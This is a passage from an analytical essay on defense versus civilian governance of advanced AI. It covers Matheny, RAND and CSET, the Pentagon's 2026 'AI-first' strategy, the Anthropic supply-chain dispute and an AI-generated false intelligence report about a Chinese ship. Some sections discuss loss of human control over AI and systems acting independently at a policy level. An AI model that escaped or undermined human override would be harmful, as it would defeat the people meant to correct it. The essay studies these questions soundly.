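Matheny also worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied threats to human survival. Its publications include the article *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (Sandberg, Matheny and Ćirković, 2008). He joined IARPA in 2009 to work on detecting biological weapons, later ran its Office for Anticipating Surprise, and became IARPA's director in 2015.

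At IARPA, Matheny was more cautious about AI than his earlier interests might suggest. He told the Harvard forum that he worried less about "Skynet and Terminator" than about "digital Flubber", meaning machines that do damage because programmers specified their task badly. Before IARPA funded a program, its staff asked how someone could use the technology against the United States, and under what conditions they would regret having created it. It is hard to tell whether Matheny brought this kind of worst-case planning with him or found it there.

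He also had influence on the civilian side. CSET states that he co-led the White House's 2016 research plan, which called for work on controlling AI that rewrites itself. The plan is one of the best pieces of evidence that civilian planners were early, yet an intelligence official helped lead it. Civilian officials also had influence on intelligence work, since they helped review the study that Allen and Chan wrote for IARPA.

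In January 2019 Matheny started the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it $55 million over five years. The foundation explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It shared Danzig's view that security officials often pursued technological superiority and neglected accidents, and it had paid to publicize his *Technology Roulette*. Two more grants to CSET in 2021 totaled about $47 million.

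If the funder's diagnosis was right, security officials were neglecting AI accidents in 2019 and needed outside money to change their minds. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that their culture had already made them alert to such risks. But the foundation was describing a gap it wanted to fill with $55 million, so it may have overstated the neglect.

Matheny went to the White House in March 2021. CSET lists three titles for him there, two of them national security posts at the science office and the National Security Council. He left in June 2022 and became president of RAND that summer. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND money to spend at his discretion, including $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. With another $10 million for biosecurity in May, the 2023 gifts came to $26 million. ChinaTalk's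 *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* puts RAND's annual revenue at over $350 million, so the gifts equaled roughly 7 percent of a year's revenue, enough to start new programs but not to direct the organization.

Matheny told RAND's interviewer that he hoped to be remembered for reducing the risk of human extinction by ".00000001 percent or greater". If he meant percentage points, that is a reduction of at least one in ten billion, and the minimum would save, on average, less than one of the eight billion people now alive. Such a reduction is a large achievement only to someone who also counts future generations, as his 2007 paper does.

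### The criticism

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023, described the wider funding network. Open Philanthropy had paid for fellows in Senate offices, the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the State Department and several think tanks through the Horizon Institute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" that came close to fearmongering. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing powerful AI would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps oversee it.

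The people involved rejected the charge. A spokesperson for the foundation said rules on frontier models would burden the largest companies most and leave smaller ones free. RAND said its guidelines stop any funder from influencing its findings, and CSET said it chose its own research. Horizon's director said it did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk, although Politico found that a 2022 document had invited applicants who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks.

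The network had some effect on policy. In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in drafting Biden's order on AI. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress, and cited a report that RAND's staff had supplied substantial drafts, especially for the section with the reporting rule. RAND said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was also accusing RAND of helping to censor Americans, so his letter is far from neutral. But even by RAND's account, people at a think tank known for defense work helped write the rule that put the civilian side ahead on loss of control.

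The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites government records showing that Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so their money does not show that they dictated anyone's views.

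None of this gives defense bodies a particular advantage, because similar networks reached civilian offices. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Eric Schmidt's philanthropy indirectly paid staff at the White House science office. Schmidt had also led the Pentagon's innovation board and the national commission on AI. A small circle of people moving between institutions explains well why the two sides produced similar ideas within months of each other, but it does little to explain why either would have been years ahead.

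### Threats and budgets

Political scientists call it "threat inflation" when officials or other elites try to create more alarm than a disinterested analysis would justify. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer collected research on it in a 2009 book about American policy after September 11. Chaim Kaufmann argued in 2004 that public debate before the Iraq war failed to correct exaggerated claims partly because the president controlled the secret intelligence. A defense ministry has a motive to exaggerate because it gets more money when the country feels threatened, and it can do so more easily because outsiders cannot check its evidence.

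The best-known example from the Cold War is the missile gap. In the late 1950s, Air Force intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and politicians demanded that the United States catch up. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet Union, American intelligence estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. Some of the error was honest, because analysts had little information about a closed country. But the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which also bought bombers and missiles.

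For AI, the budget explanation works best when the danger is that a rival will get ahead. Fear of China's progress supports larger budgets, and it appears often in defense writing on AI. Concern about loss of control supports slower purchases and more testing, neither of which a service needs to grow. Defense bodies seeking larger budgets would therefore emphasize rivals and say little about losing control of their own systems, which is close to what they did. A culture of worst-case planning would have led them to take both dangers seriously.

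JASON's study is harder to explain as threat inflation. A department that wanted to use fear of AGI to raise money could have done so in 2017, but its advisers told it to keep AGI research "modest". The 2012 directive is also a poor fit, because it imposed work on the Pentagon's own programs. Going by Rosenbach's account, the directive may have helped protect the programs that built killer drones by reassuring the public about them, but that would be almost the opposite of threat inflation.

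Civilian bodies can also benefit from threats. In May 2025, the leaders of the House China Committee (2025) cited the danger from Chinese AI when they urged the Commerce Department to give the American AI safety institute a larger role. The institute was a small civilian office with an uncertain future, and it gained powerful supporters by becoming useful against a rival.

### Why civilian departments might have waited

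Perhaps civilian departments were late because of their own rules and duties, rather than defense establishments being unusually early. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. A British law in force since 2017 requires many regulators to consider economic growth. Officials with such duties have to justify any step that slows a promising industry, and in 2016 they had no serious AI accident to point to.

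American cost-benefit rules add another difficulty. Since 1993, agencies have had to show that the benefits of a major regulation justify its costs. The White House budget office instructs them to discount future benefits, usually at both 3 and 7 percent a year. An AI accident 30 years from now with an expected loss of $1 billion would count as a loss of about $410 million today at 3 percent and $130 million at 7 percent. A $500 million program certain to prevent it would fail the test at either rate.

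The 1993 order exempts regulations that concern a military function, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an internal policy, so Carter could sign it without estimating the value of avoiding an accident. A civilian agency that wanted to impose similar rules on private companies would have needed such an estimate, and nobody had one.

Civilian officials also face demands for proof. On December 14, 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director about the new AI safety institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). According to COSSA's summary of the letter, *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that AI safety research often cited only itself, received little rigorous criticism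 and had no agreed definitions. These concerns were reasonable for a young field, and they show why an official at a standards agency might hesitate to work on a danger that nobody had yet measured.

Economic reasoning need not lead to delay. Matheny was a health economist, and cost-effectiveness analysis led him to study extinction. In an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, he suggested that others had not applied the method to extinction because it may seem impossible, inevitable or beyond anyone's control, or because the philosophical problems may seem too hard. The result of such an analysis depends heavily on whether the analyst counts future generations and how much they are discounted. No cost-benefit rule prevented a department from ordering a study, as the White House did in 2016.

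The speed of the civilian response in 2023 is the best reason to take this explanation seriously. Britain's science ministry had one researcher with experience of frontier models that June and an institute devoted to testing them by November. A ministry's culture does not change in five months, but officials could now use the models and see what they did, and the prime minister wanted action. Departments that had been waiting for evidence would behave this way once they had some. Defense establishments saw the same models, but the Pentagon did not get a committee on AGI until Congress required one for 2026.

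### Civilian bodies that plan for disaster

Some civilian bodies, such as nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and pandemic planners, also prepare for disasters that may never happen. If this habit makes an organization alert to AI risk, we would expect them to have been alert to it early, even though they have no weapons and face no enemy armies.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has thought about reactor meltdowns since it opened in 1975. Its engineers trace how a series of small failures could destroy a reactor core and estimate how likely each series is. The commission held public workshops on AI in 2021 and published a strategic plan in May 2023 to prepare its staff to review AI that reactor operators might want to use. The plan doesn't address superintelligence, and it came several years after the defense studies.

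Financial regulators acted much earlier. On May 6, 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped drive the American stock market down by about 9 percent, most of it within minutes, before it recovered. By June, the Securities and Exchange Commission had approved rules that paused trading in a large company's stock if its price moved 10 percent in five minutes. A civilian regulator had a binding rule against runaway interactions between machines more than two years before the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and eight years before CNAS warned of a "flash war". The programs were simple compared with modern AI, and the harm was financial, but the regulator acted within weeks of an accident for which it would be held accountable.

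Bank stress tests come closest to military worst-case planning. Supervisors invent a severe recession and calculate whether each bank would survive it. In the Federal Reserve's scenario for 2025, unemployment rises to 10 percent and house prices fall by a third. In November 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, warned that financial firms might come to depend on a few AI suppliers and use models whose decisions nobody could explain. The warning came in the same year as the JASON and Belfer studies. But the board was concerned with financial stability, and supervisors were slow to include AI in the stress tests. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament was still urging regulators to run AI-specific stress tests.

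Pandemic planners had the most obvious reason to care, since AI could help someone design a pathogen. In the United States, their main step was a set of rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which the White House science office published in April 2024, as Biden's 2023 order required. But long before then, Matheny had written his essay on extinction while working at the Center for Biosecurity, a civilian research group on pandemics and biological weapons. He took his concern about extinction to an intelligence agency, and health departments did not build anything similar around it.

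These bodies paid attention to AI in reactors, markets and laboratories, but said much less about AI as a danger in its own right. Defense establishments showed much the same pattern, focusing on AI in weapons. This favors responsibility over culture as the main explanation. A defender of the culture explanation could object that reactor engineers and bank supervisors work with probabilities and "severe but plausible" scenarios, so they are not worst-case planners in the military sense. This objection has some merit, but military planners also left fire and nuclear winter out of their plans when these did not fit their task.

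Lawrence Livermore is a useful case because it is a weapons laboratory within the civilian Energy Department. *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (Loss, 2018) describes a workshop that the laboratory's Center for Global Security Research held in September 2018 on whether AI would force governments to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade. The laboratory chose the question about AI closest to its own work on warheads.

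## Why did the Pentagon put speed ahead of caution in 2025 and 2026?

The Pentagon received nearly opposite instructions on advanced AI within about three weeks. A law enacted on December 18, 2025, required its leaders to form a committee on AGI and to study how people could override such systems. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" military.

The strategy is better evidence than the law of what the Pentagon wanted, because the department's head issued it, while Congress wrote the law. The rest of the defense establishment was divided. RAND had warned senators about AGI the previous spring, and former service secretaries and retired senior officers would soon support an AI company against the Pentagon in court.

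### Warnings about AGI

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. They asked what a government would have to worry about if AGI arrived, and listed five problems:

- a "wonder weapon" that suddenly gives one country a decisive military advantage
- a broader shift in the balance of power, as AGI changes economies and other sources of national strength
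- people without expertise who become able to make weapons of mass destruction
- artificial entities that act independently enough to count as players in world affairs
- instability while countries and companies race to build AGI

JASON had dismissed fears of uncontrollable machines in 2017, but Mitre and Predd treated machines with their own agency as one of several security problems. They also warned that a policy aimed at one problem can make another worse. A government that races to build a wonder weapon first may keep it from a rival, but it adds to instability and has less time to find out whether it can control its own machines.

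Mitre presented the five problems to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025. Jason Matheny had been RAND's president for almost three years by then, so RAND's work on AGI may reflect his long-standing interest in the risk of human extinction as much as any demand from the Pentagon.

Military schools and their journals also kept publishing on the subject. Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer who writes about military theory, has described a future in which people first approve what machines do in battle, then only supervise them, and finally cannot follow the fighting at all. Essays like this are speculative and don't bind the armed forces, but officers read them as part of their education.

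### A committee with senior members and a short life

Congress gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported that negotiators from both chambers had put the requirement into the compromise version of the annual defense bill.

The law names thirteen officials as members, according to the text in AGORA. Besides the two chairs, they are the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the department's chief AI officer, and the four under secretaries responsible for research, intelligence, the budget and weapons purchases. If they agreed, these officials could change what the Pentagon buys and how it fights.

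Their first task is to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. They must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from current frontier models to computer chips modeled on the brain, and work out how such systems would affect commanders in the field.

The law calls for ethical, policy and technical limits that keep people making decisions, but only "to the extent practical". Congress did not define the phrase, and an officer who thinks human approval takes too long could call it impractical.

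The deputy secretary of defense must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. It is unclear whether the Pentagon formed the committee on time, or at all. If the Pentagon waited until the autumn to form it, the members would have only a few months to study a subject that Congress expected them to discuss every quarter.

### Hegseth's strategy

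The January strategy had much more visible results. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes plans to use AI for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the memo announcing the strategy promised the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models.

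Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests before a model could control a weapon, but it does not cover a model that summarizes intelligence or drafts plans.

Hegseth wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". He thus accepted that AI might not do quite what people want, and judged that a rival's lead would be worse. A planner in the earlier payoff example makes the same choice once falling behind looks like the largest possible loss.

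The Pentagon kept its 2020 principles for AI. But Hegseth put a section on "Responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", and officials could infer from this that the principles should not slow them down much.

In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office's mission and existing programs would stay the same, so the new name is not evidence that the department was preparing for superintelligence.

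The other, more substantial change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's drone programs together. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo set October 1, 2027, as the date it would begin operating. The AGI committee's mandate runs out three months later. The command would also have commanders, troops and a budget to defend, while the committee's members all have other jobs.

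### The dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test of the new strategy was a disagreement with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

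That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These objections concern accidents and the abuse of power, and neither depends on a belief that AI will escape human control.

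When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

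Those threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's central argument was that publicly accountable officials, rather than company executives, should make military decisions. Voters choose a president, the president appoints a defense secretary, and Congress passes the laws that limit them. A company's executives answer to none of these people for how a war goes. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, adds that operations become less certain when a critical supplier keeps control over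 lawful military uses.

Michael also gave a practical reason. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which he cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports in the case, it was the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael feared Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

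Commanders can reasonably fear that a tool might fail mid-mission because its maker disapproves, but that fear has less basis in this case. Lin found that Anthropic could enforce the limits only through its contract. It had no technical means to enforce them in the version the Pentagon used, and it could not directly see what the Pentagon did with it. Amodei had also accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

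The promise to stay within the law also restricts the Pentagon less than it may seem. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The main limits on them are in Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite or waive. The Pentagon could not change the limits in Anthropic's contract on its own.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The judges disagreed about both the law and the Pentagon's motives.

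| | California, August 27, 2026 | Washington, D.C., September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 3252, with a narrow definition of supply chain risk | Supply chain security law of 2018, with a broader definition |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish the company for criticizing it | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
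| Did the lack of advance notice break the law? | Yes | No, since the company could respond afterward |
| Result | The court set this designation aside | Claude stays out of the Pentagon's systems |

Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose inner workings people cannot inspect. That left "trust" as the only factor particular to Anthropic, and the government based its distrust largely on the company's public criticism. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after declaring the company a risk, and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

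In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas took the risk more seriously, finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law covers anyone who could manipulate a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic had said it had no remote off switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version and that the Pentagon needs new versions.

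Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she thought the law targeted sabotage and deception and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat too.

Henderson's warning matters for AI safety even if the majority interpreted the law correctly. Every AI company retrains its models, so any of them could "manipulate" its product in the majority's sense. Companies that want military contracts have learned that writing a safety limit into a contract can cost them much more than the contract is worth.

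The litigation continues. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because since 2018 the full court has reversed several rulings that favored the executive.

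Not everyone with a military background agreed with the Pentagon. Former service secretaries, retired officers and former national security officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic, though they had left office and could disagree with Hegseth at less risk than a serving general.

The case also shows that the Pentagon still used worst-case planning. It decided that it could not accept the possibility that a supplier might one day disable its software, and it made what the appeals court called a "clean break" without examining each use of Claude. It did not apply this reasoning to AI itself, although it had conceded that all such models are black boxes. Caspar Weinberger made a similar distinction in 1985, when he assumed the worst about Soviet leaders but waited for better data on nuclear winter.

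### "Doom loop"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, wrote on social media that AI companies were gambling with people's lives by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. The post had more than 150 million views within days. Michael responded at a defense industry conference in Washington on September 10.

According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, the official said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of predictions about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He thought fear of data centers and of change in general had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He did not deny that AI could do harm, but he expected the free market, cooperation among companies and contact with the government to reduce it.

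Michael was right that a popular post is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Coxon's experience at a leading company makes the warning worth investigating but does not make it correct. Fear also spreads easily from one subject to another, so someone who dislikes data centers may find a prediction of extinction more convincing than they should.

His remedy is less persuasive. Market pressure works when customers notice a failure and can leave. A company that caused a catastrophe would bear only a small part of the harm, and if people permanently lost control of AI, customers would have no chance to respond. Cooperation with the government could help, but the Pentagon had just ended its relationship with Anthropic over two safety limits, and by the time of the speech it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from the company.

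As under secretary for research and engineering, Michael belongs by law to the committee on AGI. He is therefore one of the people responsible for the Pentagon's policy on uncontrollable machines, though he regarded much of the public worry about them as a loop of unfounded fear. In early October, Trump also named him one of four leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

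### The Chinese ship

Eight days after Michael's speech, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), an account of how an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. According to the article, in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

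The mistake happened in two steps, according to Schuler's summary of the story. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Readers apparently took it for ordinary intelligence work because it had the usual format.

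The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reproduces part of CNN's article, describes armed personnel getting ready to board and military planes already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped write it, found the error, and called off the boarding.

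One of CNN's sources said that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with a protest rather than with force. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon did not comment and that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to reporters. The basic story is credible, but no official has publicly confirmed it.

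American intelligence has made a very similar mistake without AI. In the summer of 1993, the United States accused China of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran on a freighter called the *Yinhe*. American forces followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals.

The *Yinhe* affair is a good reason not to blame AI for every false report, but the time available to check such reports may have shrunk since then. In 1993 the two governments had weeks to argue and arrange an inspection that China accepted. In 2026, aircraft were in the air before anyone had checked how the analyst reached the conclusion. AI can produce a polished report in minutes, and unless checking becomes faster too, more mistakes will reach commanders before anyone finds them.

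The Pentagon's existing safeguards did not fit the case well. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, and the chatbot was not a weapon. People made every decision about the boarding, so human judgment was present throughout. The "governable" principle calls for a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, which helps only if someone notices the misbehavior.

The principle that AI should be traceable might have helped. If the report had clearly stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and on what evidence, the first officer to read it could have questioned the identification. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies used different tools and safety procedures and had no single standard for checking information from AI.

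Officials did catch the error before anyone boarded the ship, which a supporter of Hegseth's strategy can fairly call a success for human review, but they caught it almost at the last moment. Participants in RAND's 2017 workshops had worried most about the time just after a new capability arrives. Giving new models to three million people within a month of release keeps the Pentagon in that period permanently.

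### Rivalry, leadership or suppliers?

Officials usually justify the speed by pointing to China. They told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind China or another adversary it might have to fight. Enemies already use commercial AI. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped a group linked to Iran from using Claude to collect the positions of American naval forces and search for weaknesses in ships' communications equipment. If AI helps an enemy find ships faster, a military that refuses to use it out of caution may lose sailors.

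Rivalry alone cannot explain the Pentagon's shift toward speed in 2025 and 2026, because it was already strong when the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020 and extended its senior review of modified weapons in 2023.

A change of leadership fits the dates much better. Within about a year of taking office, Hegseth closed and then shrank the office for long-range assessment, cut the staff that tests weapons, and wrote the January strategy. Michael, a former Uber executive, led the effort to adopt AI faster and the negotiations with Anthropic. Earlier defense secretaries also wanted more AI, but they did not call responsible AI utopian.

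The leadership explanation also has limits. In 2023, the Pentagon under President Biden announced its own program to field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones, so it would probably have sped up somewhat under any leadership. Congress must also support spending on the scale the Pentagon now wants for autonomous warfare, and its members worry about China for their own reasons.

The war with Iran can explain even less, since Hegseth issued the strategy before it began. The war did affect the dispute with Anthropic. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued, partly because judges did not want to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse.

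The Pentagon's dependence on commercial suppliers is a newer factor. When DARPA funded much of the field, the Pentagon could decide what researchers built. It now buys its most capable models from companies that make them mainly for civilians and set their own rules. Restrictions that the military might once have written into its own specifications became contract terms that a civilian executive could refuse to change.

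This dependence did not force the Pentagon to be careful, because it depends on the AI industry as a whole rather than on any one company. Hegseth admired Anthropic's product, but the department still replaced most of Claude's classified work in about six months. Competition among suppliers weakens the position of whichever company asks for the strictest limits. The department also relies on these companies for the training that makes models behave safely, because it does not train the models itself.

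Leadership therefore best explains the timing. The new leaders could justify speed by pointing to rivalry with China, an argument most of Washington already accepted. Because the Pentagon relied on companies, a disagreement about safety became a fight over contract wording. The speed of the change suggests that military culture was not a strong influence. Military habits take decades to form, and a deeply rooted habit of caution about dangerous technology should have been much harder for one secretary to set aside in a year. The habit of assuming the worst about enemies persisted because it favored speed.

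### Do looser limits make a country safer?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that a country does not have to choose between safety and security. They begin with risk thresholds, the levels of danger a society agrees to accept from a technology. Engineers developed formal thresholds for nuclear systems during the Cold War. In civil aviation, regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

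Nobody has agreed on such limits for AI models in military systems. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have instead used vague terms of their own, and have cited an arms race and human extinction to justify standards too lax for reactors or aircraft. As a result, they argue, the armed forces adopt systems that fail unpredictably and that enemies can manipulate, so lowering standards for the sake of national security makes a country less secure.

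They criticize both sides of the "doom loop" argument. They object to Hegseth's kind of haste, but they also think speculation about superintelligence distracts from ordinary engineering questions, such as how often a system gives a wrong answer. The case of the Chinese ship supports this point, since an ordinary wrong answer was enough to send planes into the air.

Thresholds matter when so many people use a system. Suppose each of the Pentagon's three million people asks an AI model one question a week, and only one answer in a million is both false and dangerous. The department would still receive about three such answers a week, or more than 150 a year, and someone would have to catch every one.

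The best objection to Khlaaf and West is that they compare AI with an ideal rather than with the people it assists. Analysts working without AI also misread manifests, as the *Yinhe* affair suggests, and they miss real threats because they cannot read everything. If AI made half as many mistakes as an unaided analyst, a threshold strict enough to exclude it would lead to more deaths. Waiting also does harm in a war, unlike waiting to certify an airliner. A defender of speed could add that the Pentagon does not need one standard for every use, because a model that drafts budgets can safely be much less reliable than one that helps choose targets.

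This reply is a strong argument against any rule that would keep AI out until it is nearly perfect. But it depends on knowing how often AI and unaided analysts go wrong at the same task, which only careful testing can show. Hegseth had sharply cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office before he told the department to hurry. Until someone makes the comparison, we can only guess whether AI makes more or fewer dangerous mistakes than analysts do.

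## What follows for who should govern advanced AI?

Someone has to test how often military AI goes wrong, and someone has to decide what to do about the results. In 2026 the Trump administration gave much of this work to security officials. Defense bodies' early start on weapons accidents is a weak argument for that choice, because an organization can notice a danger first and still manage it badly. The early civilian work on loss of control is an equally weak argument for civilian control. Earlier dangerous technologies that governments put under soldiers, spies or civilians provide better evidence.

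### The case for security agencies

Much of what testers of frontier models need to know is classified. A model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon may come from a textbook, or they may include the step that stops most countries, and usually only someone with a security clearance can tell which. Security agencies already employ such people, while a civilian office that hires an engineer from an AI company may wait months before the engineer can read a classified report.

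Security agencies also know more about rivals. Civilian testers can usually examine a foreign model only after its maker releases it, while spies may learn about it earlier. Good intelligence can calm a race as well as start one. Satellite photographs calmed one in 1961 by showing that the missile gap did not exist.

The military receives about half of federal research money. The Defense Production Act, which Biden used as the basis for his reporting rule, gives the president strong powers over private industry.

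Theft of model weights is another reason to involve security agencies. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. RAND concluded in a 2024 study that companies would probably need government help to protect weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

These advantages matter more when the danger is a thief, a terrorist or a hostile government than when it is a model that its own makers do not understand. Researchers at companies and universities do most of the work on making models accept correction, and a security clearance adds little to that work.

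### The case against them

Engineers make machines safer by studying other people's failures, but only people with clearance can learn from a classified accident report. Four people told CNN about an AI error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, which is how the public knows about it.

Rivalry can also prevent useful cooperation. Security agencies exist to give their country an advantage, so their officials may see sharing a safety method with China as helping an enemy. But in December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them and install their own. Sharing AI safety methods may be riskier, because a method that makes a model more controllable may also make it more useful in war, while a lock that prevents unauthorized launches gives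 a rival little military advantage.

A security agency that governed AI would be judging a tool it wants to use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June 2026 national security memorandum states that the agencies are both to accelerate their adoption of AI and to assure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable". A tester who reports that a model is not controllable delays a colleague's program, so the tester can feel some pressure to find the model good enough even when everyone acts in good faith.

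### What calling something a security threat does

In the 1990s the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver asked what changes when a leader calls a problem a matter of security. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which he wrote with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, describes a process called securitization. Someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that people would normally resist, including secrecy and emergency powers. Without that acceptance, the declaration is only an attempt at securitization.

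Two such declarations about AI are now competing. The first is that AI threatens humanity, so countries should slow down, test and cooperate, while the second is that a rival's AI threatens the nation, so the nation should move faster. Britain and its guests at Bletchley Park signed a mild version of the first in 2023, but it led to no exceptional measures. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 rested on the second, and within two months the Pentagon had cut off an American supplier over two safety limits in a contract.

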